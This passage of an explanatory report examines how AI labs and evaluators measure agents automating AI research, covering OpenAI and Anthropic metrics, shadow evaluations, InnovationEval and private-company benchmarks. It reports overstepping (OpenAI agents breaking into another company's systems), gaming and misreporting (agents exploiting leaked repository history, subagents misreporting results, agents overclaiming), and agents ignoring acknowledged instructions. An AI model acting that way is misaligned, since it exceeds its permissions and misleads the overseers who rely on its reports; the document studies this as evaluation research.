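In the September data, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months. OpenAI describes the November figures as covering tasks that agents complete on their own. Anyone comparing the two reports therefore has to check that "success" means the same thing in both.

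The time estimates are also uncertain. METR can pay people to do its benchmark tasks and time them, but nobody repeats a live job without an agent just to time it. If OpenAI's estimates are too high, some "four-hour" tasks really take two hours, and agents will seem able to handle longer work than they can.

### When the jobs change along with the agents

OpenAI warns that the improvement may partly reflect changes in what researchers choose to delegate. Suppose a team uses agents only to monitor training runs, where they succeed 79% of the time, and to write inference code, where they succeed 25% of the time. If monitoring grows from 10% to 30% of the jobs, the overall success rate rises from about 30% to 41%, even though the agents have not improved at either job.

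Changes in the mix of tasks may have affected the overall success rate. Between January and August, OpenAI's use of agents grew notably for technical help and monitoring runs, the two kinds of work with the highest rates in the table. However, researchers were also delegating more high-level and longer tasks, which would tend to lower the success rate. Sorting tasks by estimated human time removes some of these effects, but it still groups a two-hour monitoring job with a two-hour coding job.

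The organization's priorities also changed. Documented staff weeks spent on safety and alignment grew by 77% between January and September, with faster growth after the Hugging Face incident in July, in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems. On 20 July, OpenAI shut down the service that ran its training containers, then restored it with significant new restrictions. In August it moved work on Astra into higher-security environments. Agents in October therefore worked in a different environment from agents in March. If the new restrictions blocked some of their usual methods, the rise in success rates would understate how much the agents had improved.

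OpenAI could separate these effects by calculating what the October rate would have been with March's mix of jobs. It could also give the October agents a fixed set of jobs from March, and tests made from past work are most useful for this kind of comparison. The live figures measure how much agents help with researchers' current work, while the fixed tests show whether the agents themselves have changed. A rise in both would be much better evidence of improvement than a rise in either alone.

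We also learn little from success rates about who has the ideas. For its November report, OpenAI asked its researchers where the central ideas behind two models came from. For GPT-6 Astra, the pretraining researchers credited people with all of them, according to Infobae. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex. One credited it with key insights, and another said their own idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named. These answers rely on memory, and people may remember their own contributions better than a tool's.

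### What Anthropic means by "leads"

Anthropic measures the share of its research that AI does, rather than how often agents succeed at their assigned tasks. Its R&D Automation Index uses a scale from Epoch AI, which Raj describes in *AI is now building AI*. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involvement. At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large pieces of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads" and can complete most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises.

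Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. More than 90% of the work, including that 26%, was at AL3 or above in August. None of the areas Anthropic measured had reached AL5. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, an AI at that level would identify a problem, decide what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and put it into use without a person.

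Suppose an Anthropic researcher wants to cut the pipeline's computing time by a tenth. Claude is collaborating if she plans each experiment and Claude writes and runs the code, and leading if she states the goal and Claude does most of the rest under her supervision. Many real projects fall somewhere in between, so the 26% depends on where the rater sets the boundary between collaborating and leading. The index could also jump even if ability rises steadily. If a large group of tasks was just below the threshold for leading in February, a modest improvement could have moved most of them above it by August.

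Anthropic built the index from internal work records, including Slack messages, and used its own models to make the ratings. A model can read far more of these records than a person could and apply the same instructions to every month. But it may rate work by a similar model too highly, or take an employee's enthusiastic message at face value. A constant bias would affect the level of the index more than its trend. Changing the rating model between February and August would be worse, because a difference between the two models' ratings could look like a change in the work. Anthropic could test for both problems by having people rate a sample of the same records without seeing the model's ratings.

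OpenAI's classifier raises a similar concern because it is also an AI system judging the work of other AI systems. But its task is narrower, and it is usually easier to establish whether a training run started than whether a person was directing or merely supervising.

Anthropic replies that other companies can reproduce the measure and that outsiders can validate it (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Reproducing it would require a shared rating guide as well as a shared scale. Two companies could both use AL4 and still disagree about how much direction a supervisor may give before the AI stops leading.

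### Comparing companies that grade themselves

OpenAI's 46% and Anthropic's 26% don't show which company has automated more of its research. Suppose a team has 100 equally long jobs and gives ten to agents, which finish five, while people do the rest. The agents' success rate is 50%, but they have done only 5% of the work. If another team gives agents 80 of its 100 jobs and they finish 24, they have done 24% of the work with a success rate of 30%. Companies would be much easier to compare if they published both their success rate and the share of work they delegate.

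Measures of activity can also mislead. In mid-August, OpenAI's agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour. By October, the median researcher was using about $2,400 of agent time a day at list prices. These figures show that researchers rely heavily on agents, but eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that OpenAI hasn't shown a matching increase in scientific output. The number of experiments per researcher also reached a record in August, but OpenAI had much more computing power by then, so agents may not account for the whole increase. OpenAI expects overall progress to be slower than these measures suggest, because the tasks that are hardest to automate will delay the rest.

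A company also decides which figures outsiders see. High figures may impress investors and recruits, while low ones may help it avoid the duties that come with crossing a safety threshold, so the bias could run in either direction. OpenAI published results that make its agents look unreliable, including the 25% rate for inference code and the frequent need for human intervention. That counts against the suspicion that it reports only successes, but it doesn't rule out subtler choices, such as which tasks to group together or which month to start from.

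Naam criticizes Anthropic for releasing less detailed data than OpenAI. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access comparable to its employees'. METR has already reviewed some of Anthropic's internal data, although Naam objects that Anthropic made METR redact the most compelling evidence. Anthropic also intends to publish its measurements regularly, so readers would be more likely to notice if it dropped an awkward figure.

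OpenAI wants the law to require AI companies to track and report signs that AI is speeding up its own development. A legal duty would prevent a company from ending its reports when the figures became inconvenient. The figures would be comparable only if the rules also covered definitions, the handling of uncertain cases and changes of method. Companies will need to change their methods as agents take on new kinds of work, but they could apply the old and new methods to the same few months and publish both results. Readers could then see how much of a rise came from the new method rather than from the agents.

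## Testing agents on research that is not yet published

Research groups often finish a paper some time before they release it. During that gap, the authors know how the work turned out, but their findings aren't yet online or in any training set. An evaluator who contacts them during this period can give an agent the same question and ask the authors to judge its answer. The question comes from real research, and the evaluator doesn't need access to an AI company, because universities and public institutes have unpublished papers too.

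ResearchGym used recent papers that were already online, so its designers had to check cutoff dates and block web pages. With an unpublished paper, there is no page to block, and the agent can search the whole web as a human researcher would. This makes the test both more realistic and harder to cheat.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) call this kind of test a shadow evaluation in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* An agent works on the central question of an unpublished paper without seeing the paper, and the paper's authors grade the result as they would a conference submission. The idea came from coauthors at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, according to *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a post on AI as Normal Technology by two of the study's leaders.

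Developers had already submitted agents' papers to conferences whose reviewers don't know who wrote them. An agent called AI Scientist-v2 produced three manuscripts for a 2025 workshop, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. Kirgis and colleagues consider such results weak evidence, partly because a developer can submit many papers and announce only the acceptances. Conference decisions are also inconsistent. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, twice had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. Authors who have spent months on a question can better judge an answer to it.

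### Two questions and six days

The team chose two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One, from the UK institute, was about personas, the stable patterns in how a language model behaves. Training a model on cheerful text makes it more cheerful by changing its weights, the numbers that determine its output. Researchers can treat that change as a direction in a space of traits. The agent had to find out whether such directions can be used to break personas into parts, measure them and control them. It needed a method, evidence on whether the traits were independent, and a test of their effect on a behaviour it had not trained the model to show.

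The other paper, from the University of Toronto, was about TabPFN and similar models, which make predictions from tables of data such as patient records. These models read some labelled examples together with the new rows and predict in a single pass, without retraining. If the new rows differ from the examples, accuracy may fall without anyone noticing. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off when accuracy has fallen but not when the data have changed harmlessly, for instance because someone rescaled a column. The alarm also had to use a property specific to this type of model.

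The authors wrote the questions, helped to set budgets they thought sufficient, and graded the papers. Kirgis and colleagues say the questions contained no hints about promising paths, which slightly overstates the TabPFN case. The background given to the agent lists four features of these models that a detector could use, and describes ignoring them as a waste of useful signal. It doesn't identify a detector that works, so the agent still had most of the research to do. In both cases, someone else had already decided that the question was worth asking, so the test doesn't cover that part of a researcher's job.

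Both agents used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold that works with models from different companies. Each agent had a Linux machine, $3,000 of model credits, additional credits for GPUs, and open web access. Each could also give work to subagents (copies of the model working on separate jobs) and check its spending and remaining time at any moment.

The team also gave the agents ways to get criticism of their work. One subagent reviewed the paper as a referee would, seeing only the finished PDF and a NeurIPS review form. Three outside AI reviewing tools provided additional reviews. In earlier trial runs on the same two questions, agents had settled on an approach too soon, so the team barred them from writing for the first 48 hours unless a subagent judged the exploration sufficient.

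### Good engineering and two rejections

Both papers failed. David Africa of the UK institute reviewed the personas paper, and Viet Nguyen of Toronto reviewed the TabPFN paper.

| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2, "Reject" | 1, "Strong Reject" |
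| Reviewer's confidence (out of 5) | 4 | 5 |

The agents did the engineering without help. They read the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and compiled complete papers. When four rented GPU machines kept crashing because a system folder was missing, the TabPFN agent found the cause and fixed it. The team had surveyed twelve collaborators before the runs, and nine of the eleven who answered this part of the survey expected an agent to get stuck in a loop of errors. The only technical problem that either agent failed to solve was a bug in OpenClaw itself.

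The agents' first hypotheses were also respectable, and both reviewers said these resembled their own early approaches. Earlier research had found that training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it misbehave much more widely. The personas agent found that training only on the style of such answers, without the harmful content, didn't have this effect. Africa thought the finding was significant because it was unexpected, but otherwise not very interesting.

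The team intervened three times. First, it patched the OpenClaw bug that had been crashing sessions. The patch restarted the session after each crash with a short summary, so the agent lost some of its memory of the work. This happened 14 times in the TabPFN run and five times in the personas run. The team also added 24 hours to the original 120, because both agents had declared themselves finished with papers that their own reviewer rated "Weak Reject". Last, it asked for a more readable rewrite. The last two interventions helped the agents, so the scores, if anything, overstate what the agents could do alone.

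### Where the research went wrong

The personas agent planned 42 hours of open exploration but settled on a method after five. It had set out to show that trained traits carry over to untrained behaviour, but dropped the claim when an early test found no evidence of this. Later, a comparison with a rival technique on an equal training budget overturned the paper's new main claim. The agent spent nine hours of the extra day testing one more method, which also failed.

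Africa's main complaint was about choices made much earlier, which more computing time would not have fixed. The agent had studied five traits (formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious and technical) without giving a principled reason for picking them. He would have preferred an established scheme, such as psychologists' five personality factors. The agent measured each trait mostly by counting words from a list associated with it. This is close to circular, because a model trained on cheerful text will use cheerful words whether or not its behaviour has changed more deeply.

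The TabPFN agent considered six approaches, rejected them all within fourteen hours, and concluded that looking inside the model gives a detector no advantage. Nguyen agreed that the signals it had tried don't work, because he had seen the same in his own research. But he disagreed that a few failed signals showed that none could succeed. The agent had more than four days left to try others.

It spent much of that time on ten rounds of review and revision, and its reviewer returned "Weak Reject" every time. In both runs, the AI reviews included many of the criticisms the authors later made, including the hand-picked traits and the overgeneralization. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They gave too much weight to the most lenient of the outside tools, which had recommended accepting early drafts, and cited its verdict in their final reports.

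Each agent used less than half of its model credits and ignored instructions it had acknowledged at the start. Both papers ran onto a tenth page, over the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review.

Kirgis and colleagues describe these as failures of judgment and creative problem-solving, although some of their coauthors blame faulty reasoning or an inability to let go of a first idea. The task may also have contributed, because the agents had to deliver a paper and had no option to report that they had found nothing worth publishing. A negative-results paper was an obvious way to meet the requirement. But that doesn't explain why the agents gave up on their better ideas so early, with most of the budget unused.

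The team found no sign that either agent had hidden or distorted experiments to make its results look better. Subagents misreported results five times, and the main agent caught every case. Nguyen, who gave the lowest possible score, still praised the paper's honesty about its limitations.

### Whether a better scaffold would have helped

Because of OpenClaw's bug, the scaffold may have failed rather than the model. A reader commented on the AI as Normal Technology post that budgeting time, deciding when to stop exploring and judging when work is good enough may depend on the scaffold as much as on the model. Before the runs, most of the surveyed collaborators also thought that a stronger scaffold might rescue a failed attempt.

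The team reran the TabPFN question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. If the agent stopped with time and money left, an outer program had another copy of the model review the paper and then sent the agent back to work. The agent spent all $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours remaining. Most of the money went to trying out hypotheses, which left only a few hundred dollars for writing.

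The agent's paper again had experiments too small to support its conclusions and contributed nothing new. It did use a dataset that had shifted in the real world, which was an improvement on the Opus agent's almost total reliance on artificial changes. Both author reviews that Kirgis and colleagues print are of the Opus papers, so the comparison rests more on the team's own reading of the output.

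The rerun makes it unlikely that OpenClaw's faults explain the whole result. It doesn't rule out that a scaffold designed for long research projects would do better, and the team spent less effort on the Codex setup than on its own. After the trial runs, the team tried having a stronger model, Claude Fable 5, redesign the scaffold, with little success. Fable 5 made sweeping changes based on a single example, much as the agents had done in their research.

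The team could not use Fable 5 as the researcher because Anthropic limits what it can do in advanced AI research. Outsiders can supply the question, the computer and the graders without a company's cooperation, but they may still need the developer's permission to test the most capable models. Kirgis and colleagues were seeking access when they published.

### InnovationEval and a measured gain

Epoch AI measured success with a number instead of an expert's verdict. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarizes early results from InnovationEval, which tests whether an agent can discover a training technique as good as one that people recently invented. The first version uses Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agent can succeed with any new technique that improves performance as much as SDPO does.

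The best attempts by recent leading models achieved 15% of SDPO's gain, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of GPU time. If *b* is the score before the improvement, *h* the score with the human method and *a* the agent's score, the share of the gain is

(*a* − *b*) / (*h* − *b*).

An agent that changes nothing scores 0, and one that matches the human method scores 1. Small gains are easier to see on this scale than in ResearchGym's ratio, where rerunning the baseline on the SD-LoRA task already scores 0.986. An agent that recovered 15% of the human method's gain on that task would score only 0.988.

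Since 15% was the best result, a typical attempt presumably did worse. The figure also covers only one technique. Some techniques are much easier to match than others, so testing a different one might have produced 5% or 60%.

SDPO was already public when Epoch ran the test, so an agent with an open browser could look up the paper even though the models had not been trained on it. InnovationEval's protection is therefore closer to ResearchGym's than to a shadow evaluation's, and it will expire in the same way as ResearchGym's.

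### What each kind of grading misses

The TabPFN paper shows that the two kinds of grading can give different results. Besides its negative finding, the agent proposed its own detector, which beat two published methods, Detectron and D3M, on artificially altered data. A program that scored only this comparison would have recorded a success.

Nguyen saw three problems with it. First, the detector did much worse on data that had shifted naturally. Its AUROC, a measure on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.76 to 0.60, and the agent hadn't compared it with the rival methods on that data. Second, the agent had written its own version of D3M although the original code was public, so the detector might have beaten a poor copy. Third, the detector was more or less a method that other researchers had already published under a different name. A better-designed automatic test could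 have caught the first two problems, but catching the third takes someone who knows the field.

A measured gain is also easy to compute and stays comparable from year to year, whereas a 2 from Africa and a 2 from a future reviewer may not describe equally good papers. It gives credit for partial progress too. The 15% in InnovationEval shows that agents achieved something, while a "Reject" covers everything from a near miss to nonsense. Finally, a scoring program doesn't favor the method its designers would have used.

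But the number depends on a goal that somebody fixed in advance. An agent could recover part of SDPO's gain by carefully tuning existing settings. That would be useful engineering but not a new technique, and someone would have to read the agent's work to tell the difference. Someone also has to read it because agents may misdescribe what they achieved. Owen and Bye's subtitle is "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise". The agents in the shadow evaluation were candid about their failures, but they worked under different instructions and had a reviewer that kept rejecting their work.

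Combining the methods seems better than choosing one. An evaluator could measure the gain wherever the question allows it, then ask an expert whether the method is new and whether the experiments support it. This would have worked well for the TabPFN question, because a detector's performance can be measured, but not for the personas question, where much of the work was deciding what to measure.

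### Graders with their own solution

Authors know the question better than anyone, but they have already answered it in their own way. A grader who is disappointed not to find his own idea in the agent's paper may be harsher about everything else. Africa, for example, remarked that the agent's paper missed the point of his team's paper, which was to build a space that researchers could search when training future personas. He said he wouldn't put this side comment in a real review, and the agent's instructions never mentioned that aim. The authors also knew that an AI had written the papers.

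Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge the problem and reply that the papers were plainly poor. Most of the printed criticisms support them, because they identify flaws, such as a circular measure, that would count against any paper on the subject, whatever the reviewer's own method was. The agents' AI reviewers, which had no solution of their own to defend, raised many of the same points. That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the agents' own reviewer never accepted anything, so nobody knows whether it can recognize a good paper.

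Bias would matter much more if an agent's paper came close to the threshold. Evaluators could then send the paper to a second expert who hasn't worked on the question and doesn't know who wrote it. They could also ask another research group to spend six days on the same question and mix its paper in with the agent's. The study has no such comparison. The original authors took far longer than six days and used many more GPU hours, so it's hard to say how well a capable person would have done under the agents' conditions. The team answers that the agents left resources unused and that the reviewers objected mainly to poor choices. This is persuasive about the two papers, but the score that six days of good human work would receive remains unknown.

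Some of the study's core team are known for arguing that runaway self-improvement by AI is unlikely in the near future, and one of them also co-wrote the TabPFN paper. The team disclosed this, recruited collaborators who disagree with them, and recorded everyone's predictions beforehand. The median collaborator gave the agents a 30% chance of at least a weak accept, and one gave 95%. The team also tried to help the agents succeed by doing trial runs and giving them extra instructions and more time. For future tests, it wants people with opposing views in the core team, which would do more to settle doubts about its interpretation of the logs.

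The study also covered only two papers, both empirical and aimed at a top conference. Kirgis and colleagues accept that agents might do better on more incremental questions. They don't know how much of the progress at leading companies depends on this kind of open-ended research rather than steady improvement on well-defined measures. An agent that would fail every shadow evaluation might still speed up a training pipeline considerably. More cases would help, but each one requires willing authors, thousands of dollars and days of an expert's time, and the team spent over a hundred hours reading the logs from this study.

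### How long the protection lasts

The personas paper became public soon after the experiments ended. From then on, any agent with a browser could find the paper's answer, and later models could learn it in training. Evaluators can replace the question with one from a newer paper, but they would have to rerun older models on it to compare scores, as with SWE-rebench's fresh batches. Each attempt costs $3,000 in model credits, plus the experts' time, so this would be much more expensive than rerunning them on a set of bug fixes.

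Publishing the evaluation can also reveal part of an answer before the original researchers do. The TabPFN paper was still unpublished when the study came out, so the evaluation team withheld the detailed logs and the agent's paper, but it published the question and Nguyen's full review. In the review, Nguyen lists the internal signals the agent tried, confirms that they don't work, and names earlier papers that come close to the agent's detector. A later agent that found the review could skip several approaches that fail.

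Withholding the logs makes a run harder for outsiders to check. Outside experts can examine the personas run and decide whether Africa was fair, but for the TabPFN run they must rely on the team's account until the original paper appears. This means a shadow evaluation is hardest to check while its question is still safe to use. Evaluators could at least make the secrecy temporary by setting a date to release what they withheld.

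The web may also contain useful material about unpublished research. The researchers may have given a talk or left code in a public repository, and another group may release a similar result during the test. Most related work is legitimate help, since human researchers read it too. An evaluator should still search for close matches just before and after a run, and check the logs to see which pages the agent opened. If the agent found a paper that answers most of the question, the score is weak evidence of its ability to do the research.

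The last possible leak is through the model provider. Anthropic's model received the research question and the agents' plans and drafts, and the agents also submitted drafts to outside reviewing tools. None of this included the authors' findings, because the agents never had them. But the authors may have disclosed their findings themselves if they used an AI assistant to debug experiments or edit a draft, which sends parts of the unpublished paper to the company that runs the assistant. If that company trains on the conversations, the findings may be in its next model's training data before they are published.

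Evaluators can reduce this risk by asking the authors which assistants they used and on what terms, and by preferring models whose training data were collected before the project began. Authors who worry that a company could exploit their research question might agree only to a model that runs on the evaluator's own machines. That would rule out any model available only through its developer's servers, including the Claude and GPT models in these tests.

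## Copying a private organization's environment and keeping the copy closed

A test based on an unpublished paper usually stays out of public view only until the paper is published, whereas a company may never publish its old files. If the company agrees to share them, an evaluator can copy them as they stood on a particular day, reset the copy between runs and keep everything off the web for years. Current and future models from rival developers can then attempt the same tasks, which would give forecasters a series of comparable scores. The copy also includes history and clutter that nobody would think to invent.

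Two projects have tried this outside AI research. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) tested coding agents on private code bought from startups. *WorkWorlds* (Hua and Lian, 2026) rebuilt a pharmaceutical company from records the company had donated.

### From a live workplace to a copy

Suppose an AI company lets an evaluator copy its training pipeline. In March, one of the company's researchers worked out why training had become 20% slower, and the evaluator wants to know whether an agent could have done the same.

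The company's consent may not be enough to copy the whole environment. The company can agree to share its own code, but employees may object to sharing their messages, and the shared drive may hold a supplier's documents under a confidentiality agreement. The evaluator can ask everyone concerned for permission and leave out the material of anyone who refuses, but the resulting gaps in conversations can mislead an agent.

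The evaluator then takes a snapshot dated just before the researcher started. Code, chat and experiment logs are usually stored in separate systems. If the evaluator copies them at different times, the logs may record runs of code that isn't in the copy, and the agent may spend hours on a contradiction that the researcher never faced.

Anything written after that date can give away the answer. For code, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, Epoch deletes all of a repository's history from after the original problem report and cuts off network access. According to Morph, a company that sells coding tools, someone reported in March 2026 that the test environments for SWE-Bench Pro still contained the full history and that agents exploited it in 21 of 100 tasks. Documents are harder to clean than code, because a page from January may include a sentence that someone added in April.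 Deleting the whole page also removes the January version, which the researcher could see.

The evaluator also has to remove personal data and secrets. Replacing a name preserves more information than deleting it, provided the evaluator uses the same false name everywhere, from chat messages to code comments. Otherwise the agent can't tell that the person complaining about the erratic rack of machines also maintains it. Even with a false name, a former colleague might recognize someone from their job and the dates of their messages. Hua and Lian went further and rewrote the donated records so that none matches a real product, filing or person. Rewriting protects people better but can damage the work. An agent can assess a drug's shelf life if the drug's name is false, but not if the measurements are no longer consistent with each other. Passwords and access keys are easier to replace, although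 any program that relied on one will fail until the evaluator supplies a substitute.

The copy also needs stand-ins for live services. An evaluator can't duplicate a cluster of thousands of processors, and a smaller one will have different timings, which is a serious problem when the job is to explain a slowdown. Replaying the results of old runs takes little compute, but it works only for experiments that somebody ran, so an agent that tries a new experiment gets no result. Colleagues are difficult to replace too. A language model could play the engineer who maintains the rack, but its replies might reveal too much or contain invented facts.

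The wrong permissions can make a task too easy or impossible. An agent that can open every folder may find a manager's summary that the researcher never saw, while an agent without access to the cluster's logs can't solve the task. The evaluator therefore has to recreate one employee's permissions and keep the answer key where that employee's account can't reach it.

The tasks are based on real events. The March slowdown, for example, left a ticket, a discussion and a fix. These records probably don't include the ideas people abandoned, which are also missing from tests built on pull requests.

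Finally, the evaluator needs a grader. The company's own solution is a natural standard, but it may not be the only good one. Deng and colleagues grade code with tests from the original project, which often require particular function names or error messages, so they had people write out these requirements for the agent. When agents were given only the problem description, GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 22.7% to 8.2%. Some of the solutions that failed the tests were probably good. The written requirements make the grading fairer, but they also make the task clearer than it was for the original programmer.

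### A pharmaceutical company rebuilt from its records

Hua and Lian call their copy PharmaCo. Its records cover regulatory filings, manufacturing, quality control, suppliers and stability (how long a drug keeps). A program generates the files from structured data and produces the same company each time it runs. Agents use the record systems and internal messages through software tools that enforce the same permissions that apply to the files.

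Three settings determine what an agent sees. The revision is the version of the company's materials. The date determines which events have already happened. The seat is an employee's job, with that employee's permissions. An evaluator can change one setting without changing the others, for example by moving the agent from quality control to manufacturing on the same day. Hua and Lian add the task only after choosing all three, so the agent starts with everything the employee could see, including hundreds of irrelevant files. Two of the seats have 775 files each.

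Hua and Lian checked the construction before testing any agents. Three rebuilds produced identical files, and an audit found no seat with access to material it shouldn't have. They also planted four errors, including an unauthorized personal file and a missing piece of evidence, and their checks caught all four. Two reviewers then judged whether each seat contained enough evidence for its tasks and found one real gap, which Hua and Lian filled.

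Two experts, each with more than ten years in the industry, wrote the tasks from events in the company's history. They worked separately and then merged their versions into eight tasks, such as assessing a shelf life, auditing a change of supplier and responding to a regulator. The tasks have 72 grading criteria in total. All eight use the same revision and date, so the experiment didn't test how much those two settings matter.

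Each expert also picked a small set of files for each task, as most benchmark designers do. They could choose from the company's materials but not rename, summarize or rearrange them. Each agent attempted every task eight times, four times with everything the employee could see and twice with each expert's selection. The three agents completed 192 runs in total.

| | Experts' selected files | Everything the employee could see |
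|---|---|---|
| Criteria passed | 76.7% | 68.0% |
| Criteria for which the agent read enough evidence | 90.4% | 72.8% |
| Criteria passed after reading that evidence | 82.7% | 84.2% |
| Files and records read per run | 15.2 | 28.6 |
| Criteria passed, Claude Opus 5 | 85.8% | 79.5% |
| Criteria passed, Grok 4.6 | 78.1% | 65.3% |
| Criteria passed, GPT-5.6 Sol | 66.7% | 59.7% |

The extra files lowered scores mainly because agents failed to find the evidence. Once they had read it, they did about equally well with or without the extra files. Hua and Lian calculate that if agents had found the evidence as often among all the files as among the selected ones, the difference in scores would have disappeared. Selecting the files in advance therefore removes part of the job, and some agents benefit more than others. Grok 4.6 trailed Opus 5 by 14.2 points with all the files and by 7.7 with the experts'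 selections.

The 8.7-point difference is uncertain because it comes from only eight tasks, and its 95% interval runs from 1.0 to 15.6 points. Both conditions used the copy, so the difference measures the effect of selecting files, not the gap between PharmaCo and the real company.

Experts can also leave out too much. They chose a median of nine items per task, about 1% of the files available to the two largest seats. For the response to a regulator, one expert omitted a document that all 14 criteria depended on and added it only after a check. In a task about defending a validation, agents found the evidence equally often in both conditions but scored 13 points lower with the experts' files. Hua and Lian suggest that the experts had left out related records that help make sense of the evidence.

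Switching from one expert's selection of files to the other's changed a task's pass rate by 6.6 points on average. Hua and Lian point out that this is a third of the gap between the best and worst agents. They want benchmark designers to report how they chose their files and to try a second person's selection.

But some of the 6.6 points must be luck, because the experts picked the same files for three of the eight tasks. One of these, the shelf-life assessment, had the largest difference of any task, at 13.3 points. Its published scores work out to 20 passes in 30 for one expert's files and 24 in 30 for the other's. More runs per selection would show how much the choice of expert matters.

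The study cost about $18,000. Roughly 110 hours of experts' time accounted for $13,000, and the rest paid for the agents and the grader. The total excludes pilot tests and the labour of building the company. An AI research environment would probably cost far more, because a research agent has to run experiments, while PharmaCo's agents mostly read documents.

Hua and Lian released their results, analysis code and a fictional sample company, but not PharmaCo or the full run records. Outsiders can therefore check the calculations but not whether a particular task was fair.

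### Code from startups

Deng and colleagues, who work at the data company Scale AI, approached startups and bought their code under partnership agreements. The resulting benchmark has three parts:

- The public set has 731 tasks from 11 open repositories, and anyone can download it.
- The held-out set has 858 tasks from 12 other open repositories. The code is public but the tasks are secret.
- The commercial set has 276 tasks from 18 startup repositories. Both the code and the tasks are private, though Scale AI publishes the scores.

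The open repositories all have copyleft licences, which generally require people who distribute software built on the code to share their own source code. Deng and colleagues expect this to discourage AI companies from training on the code. A licence can't prevent training, however, and the original programmers' solutions are still online for every set of tasks except the commercial one, including the held-out set.

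In the table, the public scores come from runs with a limit of 50 steps and $2 per task.

| Model | Public set | Commercial set |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 25.9% | 15.7% |
| GPT-5 (medium effort) | 23.3% | 14.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.7% | 17.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.6% | 9.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 13.5% | 10.1% |
| GPT-4o | 4.9% | 3.6% |

Deng and colleagues also report a public score of 42.7% for Sonnet 4, from a run with looser limits. Comparing that score with the model's 9.1% on the commercial set would make the gap look four times as large as in the table. The comparison for Opus 4.1 on Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* page uses the lower public score.

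Every model did worse on the startups' code. The models may have learned the public repositories in training, and the startup tasks may also be harder. Deng and colleagues attribute the gap to the difficulty of finding one's way around a company's code, while Scale Labs emphasizes that the models hadn't seen the code before. The scores are consistent with both explanations. Within the public set, every model solved less than 10% of the tasks from some repositories, and some models solved more than half of the tasks from others. Two groups of repositories could therefore differ by several points even if the models had seen neither in training. With only 276 startup tasks, chance could also account for Opus 4.1's fall of 4.9 points, though probably not for the 10.2-point fall of GPT-5 at high effort.

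The held-out set's code resembles the public set's, so if a model did much better on the public tasks than on the held-out ones, its developer probably tuned it to the public tasks, deliberately or not. But Scale Labs reserves the held-out set for internal use and doesn't plan to put the results on its public leaderboards.

Models have improved a great deal since these tests. OpenAI, which has since audited the public tasks, reports that the best score on them rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Morph's copy of Scale's leaderboards from September 2026 ranks Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 first on both, with 61.5% on the public set and 51.5% on the commercial set. The gap between public and commercial scores has persisted despite the improvement, as either explanation would predict.

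An older approach is to hide the tasks but leave the code public. *SWE-bench-secret* (Kio, 2024) contains 457 tasks from three popular GitHub repositories. Kio never showed the tasks to the researchers whose agents he tested. They submitted their agents to his system, which ran them and removed identifying details from the output before returning it. He didn't claim that this made the repositories impossible to identify. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) keeps 76 of its 100 tasks private and has experts write original tasks for codebases they know, so the tasks have no published solutions.

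### Invented companies

An evaluator who invents a company needs nobody's consent and has no real employees to protect. *DRBench* (2025), from ServiceNow Research and several universities, has 100 tasks set in invented companies. In one, an agent has to work out how a company should change its product plans to comply with a standard. The agent searches the web and the company's emails, chat and files, then writes a report.

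Language models produced most of the material, and people checked it. A model wrote a profile of the company and of the employee asking the question. People chose a public web page, such as one about a rule for tracing groceries, and selected a question from the model's suggestions. The model then made up internal facts that would help to answer it, such as the cost of a tracing plan, and irrelevant facts to serve as distractions. It put each fact in an email, spreadsheet or other file full of plausible filler. Because the designers planted the facts, they know what a complete report should contain. They can also release everything, which Hua and Lian can't do with PharmaCo.

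Each task typically comes with 3 to 16 files, all written for that one question. This is closer to the experts' selections in PharmaCo than to the 775 files an employee there could see. Designers could add filler to match that number, but no real history would connect the added files. In a real company, a complaint from two years earlier may explain an odd decision in one document, and an agent can learn something by tracing the decision back to it.

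History is even harder to invent for AI research, because the records have to agree with the code. A language model could write a convincing log of 200 failed experiments, but an agent that reran one might get a different result and would then have good reason to distrust the rest. The evaluator could avoid this by running all 200, but that would mean doing much of the research that copying was supposed to supply.

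Hua and Lian also built three smaller companies from the public documents of real organizations, including an oncology company as it stood just before news of its drug's approval. Using public documents gives the copy a real past without a donor organization. But the later events are public as well, so a model may have learned about them in training. Hua and Lian used these companies only to check that their construction method worked elsewhere.

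### Whether an AI laboratory would take part

PharmaCo's donor is a drug company, and Scale AI bought from early-stage startups, so neither project shows whether a leading AI laboratory would hand over its research environment. In January 2026, Toner and colleagues described such environments as accessible only inside the AI companies.

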